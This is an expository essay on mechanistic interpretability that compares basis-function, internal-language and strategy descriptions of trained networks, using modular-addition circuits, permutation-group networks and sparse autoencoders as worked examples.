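# Do trained neural networks learn basis functions, a language of their own, or strategies?

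## The three descriptions and the tests that separate them

A neural network is a mathematical function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of *weights* W, adds a list of constants b, and usually applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, giving σ(Wx + b). A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts W and b in small steps until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody decides what the numbers passed between layers should represent, so researchers have to work out after training how the network reaches its answers. They call this work mechanistic interpretability.

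A layer's *activation* is the list of numbers it produces for one input. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it.

Researchers have described these internal numbers in three ways. Some treat them as *basis functions*, which are functions of the input that the network adds up with weights. Others treat them as symbols of an internal language, which the network combines according to rules. Others look for a *strategy*, the procedure that leads from input to output, which may be a single algorithm or many rules of thumb. One network can fit all three descriptions at once, so it helps to ask what each one predicts and which experiment could prove it wrong.

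### Features as directions

All three descriptions need parts, usually called *features*, meaning properties of the input that the network represents and uses. In a 2022 note, *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah considered several definitions of the term and was unhappy with most of them. If a feature is a property that people can articulate, then features that humans don't understand are excluded. If any function of the input counts, then "car and cat" is as good a feature as "car", which seems wrong. He preferred to define features as the independent units into which an activation decomposes, though he conceded that this is fuzzier.

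Most work adds an assumption about geometry. The *linear representation hypothesis* holds that a feature corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of possible activations, and that projecting an activation onto the direction shows how strongly the feature is present. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) spells out the resulting picture, in which an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength:

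a(x) = s₁(x)·d₁ + s₂(x)·d₂ + … + sₙ(x)·dₙ

The directions d stay fixed and the strengths s vary with the input x.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 2 new papers that used the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025. They complain, with some justification, that many of these papers don't say what would falsify the hypothesis. The strong version, that all features are directions, has counterexamples. Some recurrent networks store a token's position in concentric shells, and some language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample isn't one of those features. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim to name a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset. An older result shows why the dataset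 matters. Adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors, which predate transformers, solved 75% of the analogies ("a is to b as c is to …") in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

Whether the circle of weekdays is a counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis depends on whether a linear feature must be one-dimensional. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a circle lies in a plane, and that a linear change of coordinates turns planes into planes just as it turns lines into lines. On their reading, a feature can be linear without being one-dimensional. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings, which seems about right.

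### What each description predicts

The basis-function description comes from ordinary curve fitting. Choose some functions, say x, x² and x³, or sines and cosines of various periods, and write the output as a weighted sum:

f(x) = c₁φ₁(x) + c₂φ₂(x) + … + cₙφₙ(x)

If this description is right, a small set of such functions will rebuild the network's activations, or its output, with little error. The sum of feature directions above has this form, with the strengths as the functions and the directions as the weights, so if that sum holds for a layer, the layer has a basis description.

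The claim that a network learns basis functions is trivially true of any network with a linear last layer. Wilson (2025) observes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that most kinds of statistical model have the form wᵀφ(x), with fixed functions φ and learned weights w. A neural network has the form wᵀφ(x, v), where v stands for the weights of the earlier layers and φ for everything those layers compute. Its output is therefore a weighted sum of learned functions, whether it plans ten moves ahead or has memorized its training set. The claim becomes informative when we add that the functions are few, that they are simple enough to write down, that the network reuses them across tasks, or that separately trained networks learn the same ones, because each of these could be false.

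An internal language needs reusable symbols and rules for combining them, so that meaning depends on the role each symbol plays. Adding up one vector per word is not enough, because "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same sum. Tensor product representations are one mathematical scheme for combining symbols with roles using vectors, and the language of thought hypothesis holds that human minds use such a language. If a network has an internal language, a symbol should keep its effect when the context changes, and the network should be able to handle combinations that were not in its training data.

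People who say that a network has "a language of its own" often run three claims together:

- Its internal states have combinatorial structure, that is, parts and rules for joining them.
- One vocabulary serves across contexts, so that a direction means the same in a French sentence as in an English one.
- A person could translate this vocabulary into human words.

These properties can easily occur separately. A network could have a combinatorial code whose symbols match no human concept. A list of a thousand detectors with clear English labels ("car", "negation", "Tuesday") is fully translatable but has no grammar. Sharing can also fail, since directions can drift between layers and between languages, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). Lee and colleagues note that two groups both studied "gender", one through pairs like king and queen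 and the other through sentences about nurses, but the common label doesn't guarantee that they found the same feature.

If a network has learned a strategy, its intermediate results should appear in a causal sequence, so that changing an early one changes the later ones that depend on it. Its mistakes should also follow from the procedure. For example, a pupil who adds in columns but forgets to carry gets 75 for 47 + 38, which is exactly ten too low, while one who estimates might answer 80 or 90. Even if both pupils are right most of the time, we can tell their methods apart by their errors.

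Olah's note compares activations to the variables of a computer program and weights to its instructions, which helps to show how the descriptions fit together. The line "y = x + 5" means little until we know what x and y hold. Similarly, a claim about strategy means little without some account of the features. But even a complete list of features, with a grammar, doesn't show which operations the network performs on them.

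### One small network, described three ways

Two ReLU units are enough to compute the absolute value of a number:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

| Input x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

In terms of basis functions, this network is a sum of two ramps, each with weight 1. At x = −3, the sum is 0 + 3. As a strategy, the network is the rule "flip the sign if negative". It is also a code for sign and size, in which the sign is given by which unit is active and the size by how active it is. The last layer keeps the size and drops the sign. All three descriptions are correct for every input, so no amount of input–output data can favour one of them. Looking at the hidden units doesn't help either, because all three descriptions imply the same activations there.

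Changing the hidden activation directly separates the descriptions a little better. If we set it to (2, 3), a state that no input produces, the output is 5, as the sum predicts. The rule and the code make no prediction here, because no number is both positive and negative. This favors the sum, though a defender of the rule can fairly answer that the case never happens.

Fit doesn't even show us which sum a network computes. The formula |x| = 2·ReLU(x) − x is also correct, and a network can compute it with one ReLU unit and a direct connection from input to output. This network has the same outputs as the two-unit network but different parts. Tampering does distinguish them here, because switching off ReLU(x) at x = 3 changes the two-unit network's output to 0 and the other's to −3.

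### Why behaviour does not fix a basis

Suppose a network applies a matrix W₁ and then a matrix W₂, with nothing nonlinear in between. Pick any invertible matrix A, replace W₁ by AW₁, and replace W₂ by W₂A⁻¹. The A and its inverse cancel:

(W₂A⁻¹)(AW₁)x = W₂W₁x

Every output stays the same, but the middle activation changes from h to Ah. If A is a rotation, a feature that was on one coordinate may now spread over many. If A stretches some directions and not others, the angles between features also change.

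Real transformers contain such places. An attention head, the component that moves information between token positions, computes a "query" vector for one token and a "key" vector for another, and in its standard form scores the match by their dot product. Yao and colleagues show that multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged but changes the angles between keys. KeyDiff saves memory by discarding tokens based on how similar the directions of their keys are, so it can discard different tokens for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Yao and colleagues accept that training produces one particular set of weights with a definite geometry, but argue that a claim about anything more general than that one network needs evidence from repeated training runs.

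Element-wise nonlinearities remove much of the freedom. A ReLU acts on each coordinate separately, so it matters which coordinates the network uses. In the absolute-value network, swapping the two units, or doubling the input of one and halving its output weight, doesn't change the network's output. But rotating the pair (x, −x) by 45 degrees before the ReLU turns it into (√2·x, 0). At x = −3 the ReLU then returns (0, 0), and no later matrix can recover the 3.

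Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which transformations of a layer leave the network's output unchanged, provided the next layer undoes them. Without a nonlinearity, any invertible matrix does. With ReLU, only reorderings of the units and positive rescalings do, and with the sigmoid, an S-shaped function common in older networks, only reorderings do. They checked the ReLU result on small image classifiers by transforming one layer, freezing everything up to that point and retraining the rest for 50 epochs. A permitted transformation reduced accuracy far less than a random rotation. In ResNet-50, a standard image network, they also found that single neurons were easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons, and that this advantage disappeared in models without an activation function at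 the point they examined.

In practice, the coordinates of the residual stream have some special meaning. In theory they should have none, because layers only add to the stream and no operation there singles out the coordinates. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes the discrepancy to Adam, a common training algorithm that normalizes its updates separately for each dimension. Even where a ReLU singles out the neurons, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which is one reason researchers train sparse autoencoders, small networks that search for better directions.

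### Five tests

A *probe* is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a chosen property from activations. Under the definition Lee and colleagues propose, a layer represents a property linearly if, for some matrix W and constant b, the average error of W·a(x) + b over a stated set of inputs is no larger than a stated tolerance. An accurate probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the network extracts it. In the absolute-value network, for example, subtracting the second unit from the first recovers x exactly, including its sign, but the output layer discards the sign. If a probe is inaccurate, the property may be absent or present in a nonlinear form, or the researcher may have chosen a different variable from the one the network keeps.

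The natural test of a basis claim is to reconstruct an activation from the proposed parts, put the reconstruction in place of the original, and let the network continue running. If the network still performs about as well, the parts contain the information the later layers use. *Circuit Tracing* extends the idea from activations to computation with a "replacement model", in which some of a language model's layers are replaced by more interpretable components that imitate them.

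A good imitation can still work differently from the original. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained a transcoder, a small network that predicts a layer's output from its input using few active features, to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each coordinate. On random inputs, the transcoder learned almost exactly the two ReLU functions that make up each absolute value. But when one input, with ones in its first three places and zeros elsewhere, made up 5% of the data, the transcoder also learned a feature for that specific input, which the original layer doesn't have. This happened because training favors few active features, and one memorized feature can replace three ordinary ones. Penalizing differences in slope between the copy and the original mostly fixed the problem. Olah presents the work as preliminary, but one example is enough to show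 that such a mismatch is possible.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a toy model that computes with logic gates. In the paper, replacement components match the model's behaviour but turn a chain of several steps into a sum of single steps. A cross-layer transcoder can therefore make a strategy look like a sum of basis functions.

In an *intervention*, the researcher changes an activation during a run and checks whether behaviour changes as the description predicts. A common form copies part of the activation from a run on one input into a run on another. If that part holds "the subject is plural", copying it into a run with a singular subject should make the verb plural. Of the tests, this is the one that tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers often intervene by shifting the activation in the direction of a probe's weights.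 Yao and colleagues explain that this requires an extra assumption, because stretching an axis by a factor of two doubles a displacement along it but halves the probe weight needed to read the same value.

Passing an intervention test does not single out one explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to try every sub-network, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each of these could be read as logic gates in 535.8 ways. They then took two different algorithms for XOR and searched for places in the network where swapping the intermediate values always had the effect that the algorithm predicts. They found 159 such matches, including some for each algorithm.

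Larger networks had more readings. The median number from the sub-network search was 38 with two units per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. These are toy networks, and the problem may be smaller in large language models, but Méloux and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who expect it to disappear with scale. An intervention is therefore better at refuting a description than at confirming it. A wrong prediction counts against the proposed mechanism at the proposed place, but other descriptions may also predict a correct result.

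Generalization to unseen combinations is most relevant to the language description. For example, a network can be trained on red squares, blue squares and red circles, then tested on blue circles. It should succeed if it has separate parts for colour and shape, but may well fail if it has memorized pairs. Lee and colleagues mention a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues in which embeddings combined attributes such as gender, age and occupation additively, and did so better than when the attributes were randomly shuffled. Success of this kind is evidence against a lookup table, but it doesn't establish a grammar, since plain addition can combine colour and shape without any rules. Extrapolation doesn't require symbols either. In Wilson's example, a network that estimates the angle of a face can handle a 60-degree rotation after seeing only distant angles, because it has learned which faces to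 treat as similar. Cases like the dog and the man are more informative, because the same parts in different roles must give different results.

Finally, researchers can train a second network from a different random start and check whether it learns the same parts. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another, using 32 pairs of networks with accuracies around 91%. When the joining layer could only reorder and rescale channels, accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. A joining layer that could also mix channels did better, so the two networks had more in common than matching channels one to one could capture.

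Whether two networks count as having learned the same functions depends on which differences the measure ignores. Yao and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that a measure that ignores every invertible linear map generally can't distinguish two networks once the activations have at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs. Agreement under a sensible measure makes a basis claim nontrivial, because the functions are then unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But agreement doesn't show that the networks use those functions. Two networks can share a feature because the same pattern appears in their training data, even if neither relies on it to produce its answers.

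## Modular addition: small networks that compute with sines and cosines

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. For a prime p, the inputs a and b are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, and the answer c is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. For example, 3 + 5 gives 1 when p = 7.

The task is a good test case because it has only p² possible inputs, so researchers can check a description on all of them, and because mathematicians already know which basis functions suit it. The network receives each number as an arbitrary token. Nothing in the input shows that 4 follows 3, so the network must learn any order among the numbers during training.

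### Why sines and cosines suit the task

Each number a can be placed on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the *frequency*, the number of times the points go round the circle as a runs from 0 to p. The point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), are Fourier features of a. Adding b to a rotates the point by wb. Since p steps make a whole number of turns, sums that differ by p land on the same point, as addition modulo p requires.

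To find the coordinates of the sum, we need the angle-addition identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

We can then compare the sum with any candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

For a given candidate, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants, so this comparison is just a weighted sum, which an output layer can compute. Its value is 1 when c is the right answer and lower otherwise. Adding up several frequencies gives the full score:

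score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the scores are:

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but its lead shrinks as p grows. For p = 113, the runner-up scores cos(2π/113), which is only about 0.0015 below 1. Choosing another k only changes which wrong answer comes second. Using several frequencies widens the lead, because they have different runners-up and only the right answer scores highest at all of them.

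Any function of the numbers 0 to p − 1 is a weighted sum of sines and cosines if we allow enough frequencies, so a Fourier description of a network is informative only if the network uses few frequencies and fails when we remove them.

### Taking one network apart

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes a network that meets both conditions. They trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 ReLU neurons on 30% of the 12,769 input pairs for p = 113. The network eventually answered nearly all the other pairs correctly, so it can't have been a lookup table.

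They first measured how much of each frequency was in the embeddings, the vectors that the network assigns to its input tokens. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were present in significant amounts, and the later layers used five of them: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five have equal weight in the formula above, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6. That lead of about 2.4 is far safer than the 0.0015 from a single frequency.

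The same frequencies appeared throughout the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with sines, cosines and their products at a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activity. The matrix from neurons to outputs had effectively ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Along these directions, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) explained between 93% and 98% of the variance in the neurons' activity. A sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 95% of the variance in the network's output scores.

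Nanda and colleagues then found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores sharply increased the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Keeping only the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest was apparently noise. When they deleted the ten directions from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

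They also used the frequencies to study *grokking*, in which a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. For about the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized its training pairs and did not use the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, its performance on those pairs depended increasingly on the five frequencies, while its loss on unseen pairs hardly changed. Test accuracy jumped only after that, as weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removed what was left of the memorized solution. The circuit therefore formed well before test accuracy improved. Because Nanda and colleagues tracked the frequencies of the finished network, their method can explain the jump afterwards but can't predict when it will come.

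These results strongly support describing the networks in terms of basis functions, because a small set of functions fits them closely and the interventions succeeded. They are weaker evidence about the procedure the networks follow, because we can find cos(w(a+b)) in the neurons without knowing how the network computed it.

### Clock and Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found two ways that transformers compute modular addition. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with constant attention, which adds up the information from the two inputs. Both kinds usually placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently.

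The *Clock* procedure uses the angle-addition identities. It multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b to get the coordinates of the sum. A transformer can do this with attention, because attention multiplies vectors by weights that depend on the input.

The *Pizza* procedure doesn't need to multiply the inputs. It takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

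The part in the second bracket is a direction, and it depends only on a + b. All pairs with the same answer therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The plane divides into thin slices around these lines, hence the name. To find the slice, the network has to ignore which side of the centre the midpoint is on and double its angle. Absolute values do both, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and a ReLU layer can easily compute absolute values. The resulting score is

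|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

This is the Clock score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. With p = 7 and k = 1, four pairs that all sum to 1 give the right answer these scores:

| Inputs a, b | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3, 5 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 2, 6 | 1 | 0.22 |

The Pizza algorithm works poorly when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then near the centre. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 have the same midpoint as 2 and 8, although the sums are different.

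Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the networks apart. They compared how the score of an answer changes after a small change to the embedding of a and after a small change to the embedding of b. The two effects should be the same in Pizza, because only the sum of the embeddings matters, but they generally differ in Clock, because the effect of changing one input depends on the other. Their average similarity was 99% in a typical network with constant attention and 33% in one with ordinary attention. Zhong and colleagues also measured how far a − b determines the score of the right answer, on a scale where 0 means that it determines the score completely. The value was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one.

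The most convincing evidence comes from the networks' errors. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the constant-attention network's embeddings, its accuracy fell to 33% overall and to zero for particular values of a − b, as the Pizza algorithm predicts. With three circles it reached 91%. The ordinary network was still perfect with three circles, and with one its accuracy did not depend on a − b. So the full Pizza network answers correctly because, at values of a − b where some circles fail, others still work.

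With one circle left in, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%. Without the Pizza formula for comparison, 75% might look like a good fit.

Whether a network learns Clock or Pizza depends partly on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied how much of the learned attention they kept, and found a fairly sharp transition from Pizza to Clock as attention increased. The transition came later in wider networks. But after several tries, they also got a Pizza network with ordinary attention. Some networks may use Clock for some circles and Pizza for others.

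These results cover a minority of the networks Zhong and colleagues trained. Only 34% of the successful one-layer transformers passed their strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left them for later work.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are versions of one abstract algorithm. They trained both kinds of transformer, as well as multilayer perceptrons (which have no attention) with one to four layers.

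McCracken and colleagues' argument depends on relabelling the numbers. For example, if p = 7 and a neuron's input follows a cosine at frequency 3, the input rises and falls three times as the number runs from 0 to 6. If we list the numbers in steps of 5 instead, as 0, 5, 3, 1, 6, 4, 2, it rises and falls only once. (The step is 5 because 3 × 5 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 7.) They apply the appropriate relabelling to each neuron, and find that neurons from Clock networks, Pizza networks and perceptrons then look much the same. Each is active on a run of neighbours in its own ordering, such as 2, 0 and 5 in this example, which they call an *approximate coset*.

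In modular addition, an exact coset is a set of equally spaced numbers. For example, the numbers below 91 that leave remainder 3 when divided by 7 form one coset (3, 10, 17 and so on), and those that leave remainder 10 when divided by 13 form another (10, 23, 36 and so on). Only 10 is in both sets. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees a single shared number for any pair of remainders, one for 7 and one for 13, so we can add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 and combining the results. A prime modulus can't be split up this way, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version of this method. In the example of 3 + 5 modulo 7, frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1 and 2, and frequency 3 gives them to 1, 3 and 6, so only the right answer, 1, gets a positive score from both.

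This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. McCracken and colleagues prove that a number of random frequencies proportional to the logarithm of the modulus is enough to give the correct answer a reasonable lead over wrong ones. By their formula, four random frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4 when the modulus is 113. The number of frequencies in their trained networks grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus. When the modulus was the composite number 66, networks of every architecture tended to use frequencies that give exact cosets, as we would expect if they do something like the Chinese remainder theorem.

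A perceptron with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learns all the available frequencies, whose number is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or trainable embeddings reduces that number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why. In the later layers of transformers, simple waves in a and b are not enough to describe some neurons. Describing these also takes terms in a + b, like those in Nanda and colleagues' network.

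Whether this makes Clock and Pizza the same procedure depends on how much detail we want a procedure to include. McCracken and colleagues compare the two to implementations of one search algorithm with different data structures, which seems fair. But the distinction between Clock and Pizza predicts which pairs a one-circle network will get wrong, and the abstract algorithm does not. The abstract algorithm is to choose some frequencies and combine waves at those frequencies to get the answer, which is little more than a description of the basis. It unifies Clock and Pizza largely by leaving out the steps in which they differ.

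### Images and multiplication

The same basis appears in a diffusion model, a network that makes images by gradually removing noise. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, trained one to add modulo 23, using the handwritten letters A to W for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. They held out a + b and b + a from training together, so that the model couldn't answer one by swapping the inputs of the other.

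When each letter had one fixed picture, the model memorized the training pairs and generalized much later, as the transformers had. Its attention layer contained separate waves in a and b, mostly at frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. At the input to the next layer, products of these waves had largely replaced them. Along the directions associated with the output images, the products combined as in the angle-addition identities, which is the pattern of Clock, with attention multiplying the waves.

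Kim and colleagues found that, with 256 pictures per letter, the model did the arithmetic early in denoising and refined the picture later. When they gave it a wrong letter with some noise added, it could correct the letter only up to a certain point in the process. A measure of how concentrated the internal frequencies were predicted this point quite well (R² = 0.84).

Researchers can easily miss a simple basis, as work on multiplication shows. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime, but earlier work found all frequencies mixed together in them, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to analysing the networks with the wrong waves. Apart from 0, every number modulo a prime is a power of some fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, starting from 3⁰. Since 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, we can multiply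 them by adding the exponents to get 3⁶, which is 1, the remainder when 8 is divided by 7. If we list the numbers by exponent, multiplication becomes addition and the usual waves apply. Analysed in this way, a one-layer transformer that multiplied modulo 113 used only a few frequencies, and its neurons fell into clear groups. Finding many frequencies in one basis is therefore poor evidence that a network has no simple basis.

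### Permutations: matrices or cosets

Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of operations in which doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single operation from the set, and each has an inverse that undoes it. The 120 ways of shuffling five items form another group, but unlike in modular addition, the order of two shuffles can change the result. Two teams trained the same kind of small network to combine these shuffles and came to different conclusions about how it works.

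Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, described it in terms of matrices. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix ρ(g) to each operation g so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining operations. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)·ρ(c⁻¹), which is highest when c = ab. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the score from earlier, so the algorithm in Nanda and colleagues' network is a special case.

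In the most closely studied network, two representations, the *sign* (a single number) and the *standard* representation (4 × 4 matrices), accounted for all the variation in the embeddings and 85% of the variation in the output scores. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that corresponded to the standard matrix of ab raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while removing the parts that corresponded to a and b separately had no effect. Other training runs often used other representations, so separately trained networks use basis functions from the same family, but not always the same ones.

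Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation. They concluded that the network uses cosets.

The six shuffles of three items illustrate the idea. We can sort them into three pairs by where they send the item in slot 1. The pair that leaves it in place is a *subgroup*, because combining its members always gives a member of the same pair. The other two pairs are cosets of this subgroup. Sorting the shuffles by which slot's item they move to slot 3 also gives three pairs.

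To check whether "b, then a" moves the item in slot 1 to slot 3, the network needs only the slot where b puts that item and the slot from which a moves an item to slot 3. If both are slot 2, for example, the item ends up in slot 3, wherever the shuffles move the other items. A neuron can compare the two slots by addition. b contributes 2, 0 or −2 depending on where it puts the item, and a contributes the opposite number for the same slot, so the total is zero exactly when the slots match. A ReLU also outputs zero when the total is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. The two outputs add up to the absolute value of the total, as in the two-unit network described earlier. With five items, 25 such comparisons identify every shuffle.

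Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on shuffles of five items and 100 on shuffles of six. For over 99% of the neurons, they found a subgroup whose cosets accounted for at least some of the variation in the neuron's input. This standard is lenient, especially because they searched every subgroup, but for most neurons the variation left within cosets was negligible. Their interventions were more specific tests. If only a total of zero matters, reversing the signs of both contributions should not hurt accuracy, but reversing one should hurt it severely. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with one reversed. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which should make each comparison cleaner, kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the loss.

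Chughtai and colleagues' tests could succeed even if the network doesn't multiply matrices, because functions of the form "this shuffle sends slot 1 to slot 3" are, apart from a constant, weighted sums of the entries of the standard matrices. Under both accounts, the network therefore uses largely the same subspace of functions, and a test that removes or keeps the whole subspace can't distinguish them. Stander and colleagues also prove that the output scores would correlate with the traces under their account. To distinguish the two accounts, they looked at how neurons are grouped within the subspace. The output weights of neurons for the same coset had an average correlation of 81%. The correlation was close to zero for neurons that shared only a family of related subgroups, and often a representation. This suggests that the network computes with cosets as its units.

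### Explanations that support a proof

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) tests explanations more strictly, by using them to prove that a network is accurate. Running the network on every pair of inputs would also show how accurate it is, but a good explanation should make a shorter proof possible. For example, if a neuron's input is constant on each coset, checking one member per coset is enough.

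The proof has to hold for the actual weights, so a program calculates the margin by which an idealized version of the network scores the right answer above the others, and how far the real network could fall short of that margin. It counts an input pair as correct only if the margin is larger than the possible shortfall. Wherever the explanation leaves something open, the program must assume the worst case, so a vague or incomplete explanation gives a poor guarantee.

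The coset explanation gave guarantees that were too weak to be useful. The paper's own explanation, which uses sets of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange, gave useful guarantees for more than half of the trained networks. It combines elements of both earlier explanations, since the vectors in such a set can correspond to the cosets of a subgroup.

Stander and colleagues may still be right about cosets despite the failed proof. A true description can omit details that a proof needs, and someone may find a better way to turn cosets into a proof. But the failure does show that their description of the result as "completely reverse engineered" was too strong. The new account is also incomplete, since some networks fall outside the useful guarantees.

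The evidence that networks use sines and cosines for modular addition is about as strong as such evidence gets. Several groups have found them in different architectures, and interventions confirm that networks depend on them. The number of frequencies and whether the embeddings form neat circles vary with the network's design. Language models also have Fourier features for numbers, but this doesn't show that they add in the same way.

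The procedures took longer to identify, even though these researchers could test every input and knew the relevant mathematics, mainly because rival procedures use the same functions. Fitting or deleting those functions can show that a network needs them. To identify the procedure, the researchers needed tests in which the rival procedures would produce different results, such as measuring the errors of a network with only one circle left.

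## Sparse dictionaries: looking for one basis in a language model's activations

Researchers studying modular addition already knew which functions to look for, but nobody has such a list for a language model, whose activations must represent grammar, facts, tone and much else. Since 2023, researchers have therefore often trained a sparse autoencoder on a model's activations and studied the resulting dictionary of directions as candidate features. If the model used those directions, they would give a layer an informative basis and might also be the vocabulary of an internal language. But a sparse autoencoder produces a dictionary whether or not the model uses it, so researchers still have to show that the model does.

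### More features than dimensions

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, perhaps because of *superposition*, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues studied this in toy models in 2022.

A space with n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions, but many more fit if features don't have to be exactly perpendicular. For example, three directions of length 1 can lie in a plane 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, reading the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so three features fit into two dimensions without error when only one is active at a time. If the first two are both active with strength 1, each reads 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are, they cancel and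 every reading is zero.

Superposition therefore works only if few features are active at once. This is plausible for text, since most properties a model might track are absent from most sentences. Large layers also have room for more features that hardly interfere with each other. Two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions, the width of the smallest GPT-2 model, typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04.

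If features are in superposition, each neuron responds to many of them. Looking at neurons one by one then can't separate the features, and neither can an ordinary change of coordinates, because 768 coordinates are too few to give each of several thousand features its own.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder rebuilds its own input. A sparse one receives an activation a and first computes a list of strengths z, usually much longer than a:

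z = σ(W_enc·a + b_enc)

This is the *encoder*. The nonlinearity σ makes the strengths zero or positive. The *decoder* then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum:

â = W_dec·z + b_dec = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m·d_m + b_dec

The columns d₁ to d_m of the decoder matrix are the dictionary, and z gives the strength of each entry for this input. Training minimizes

‖a − â‖² + λ·S(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes using many entries for an input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The simplest choice for S is the sum of the strengths. TopK autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest strengths. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each entry.

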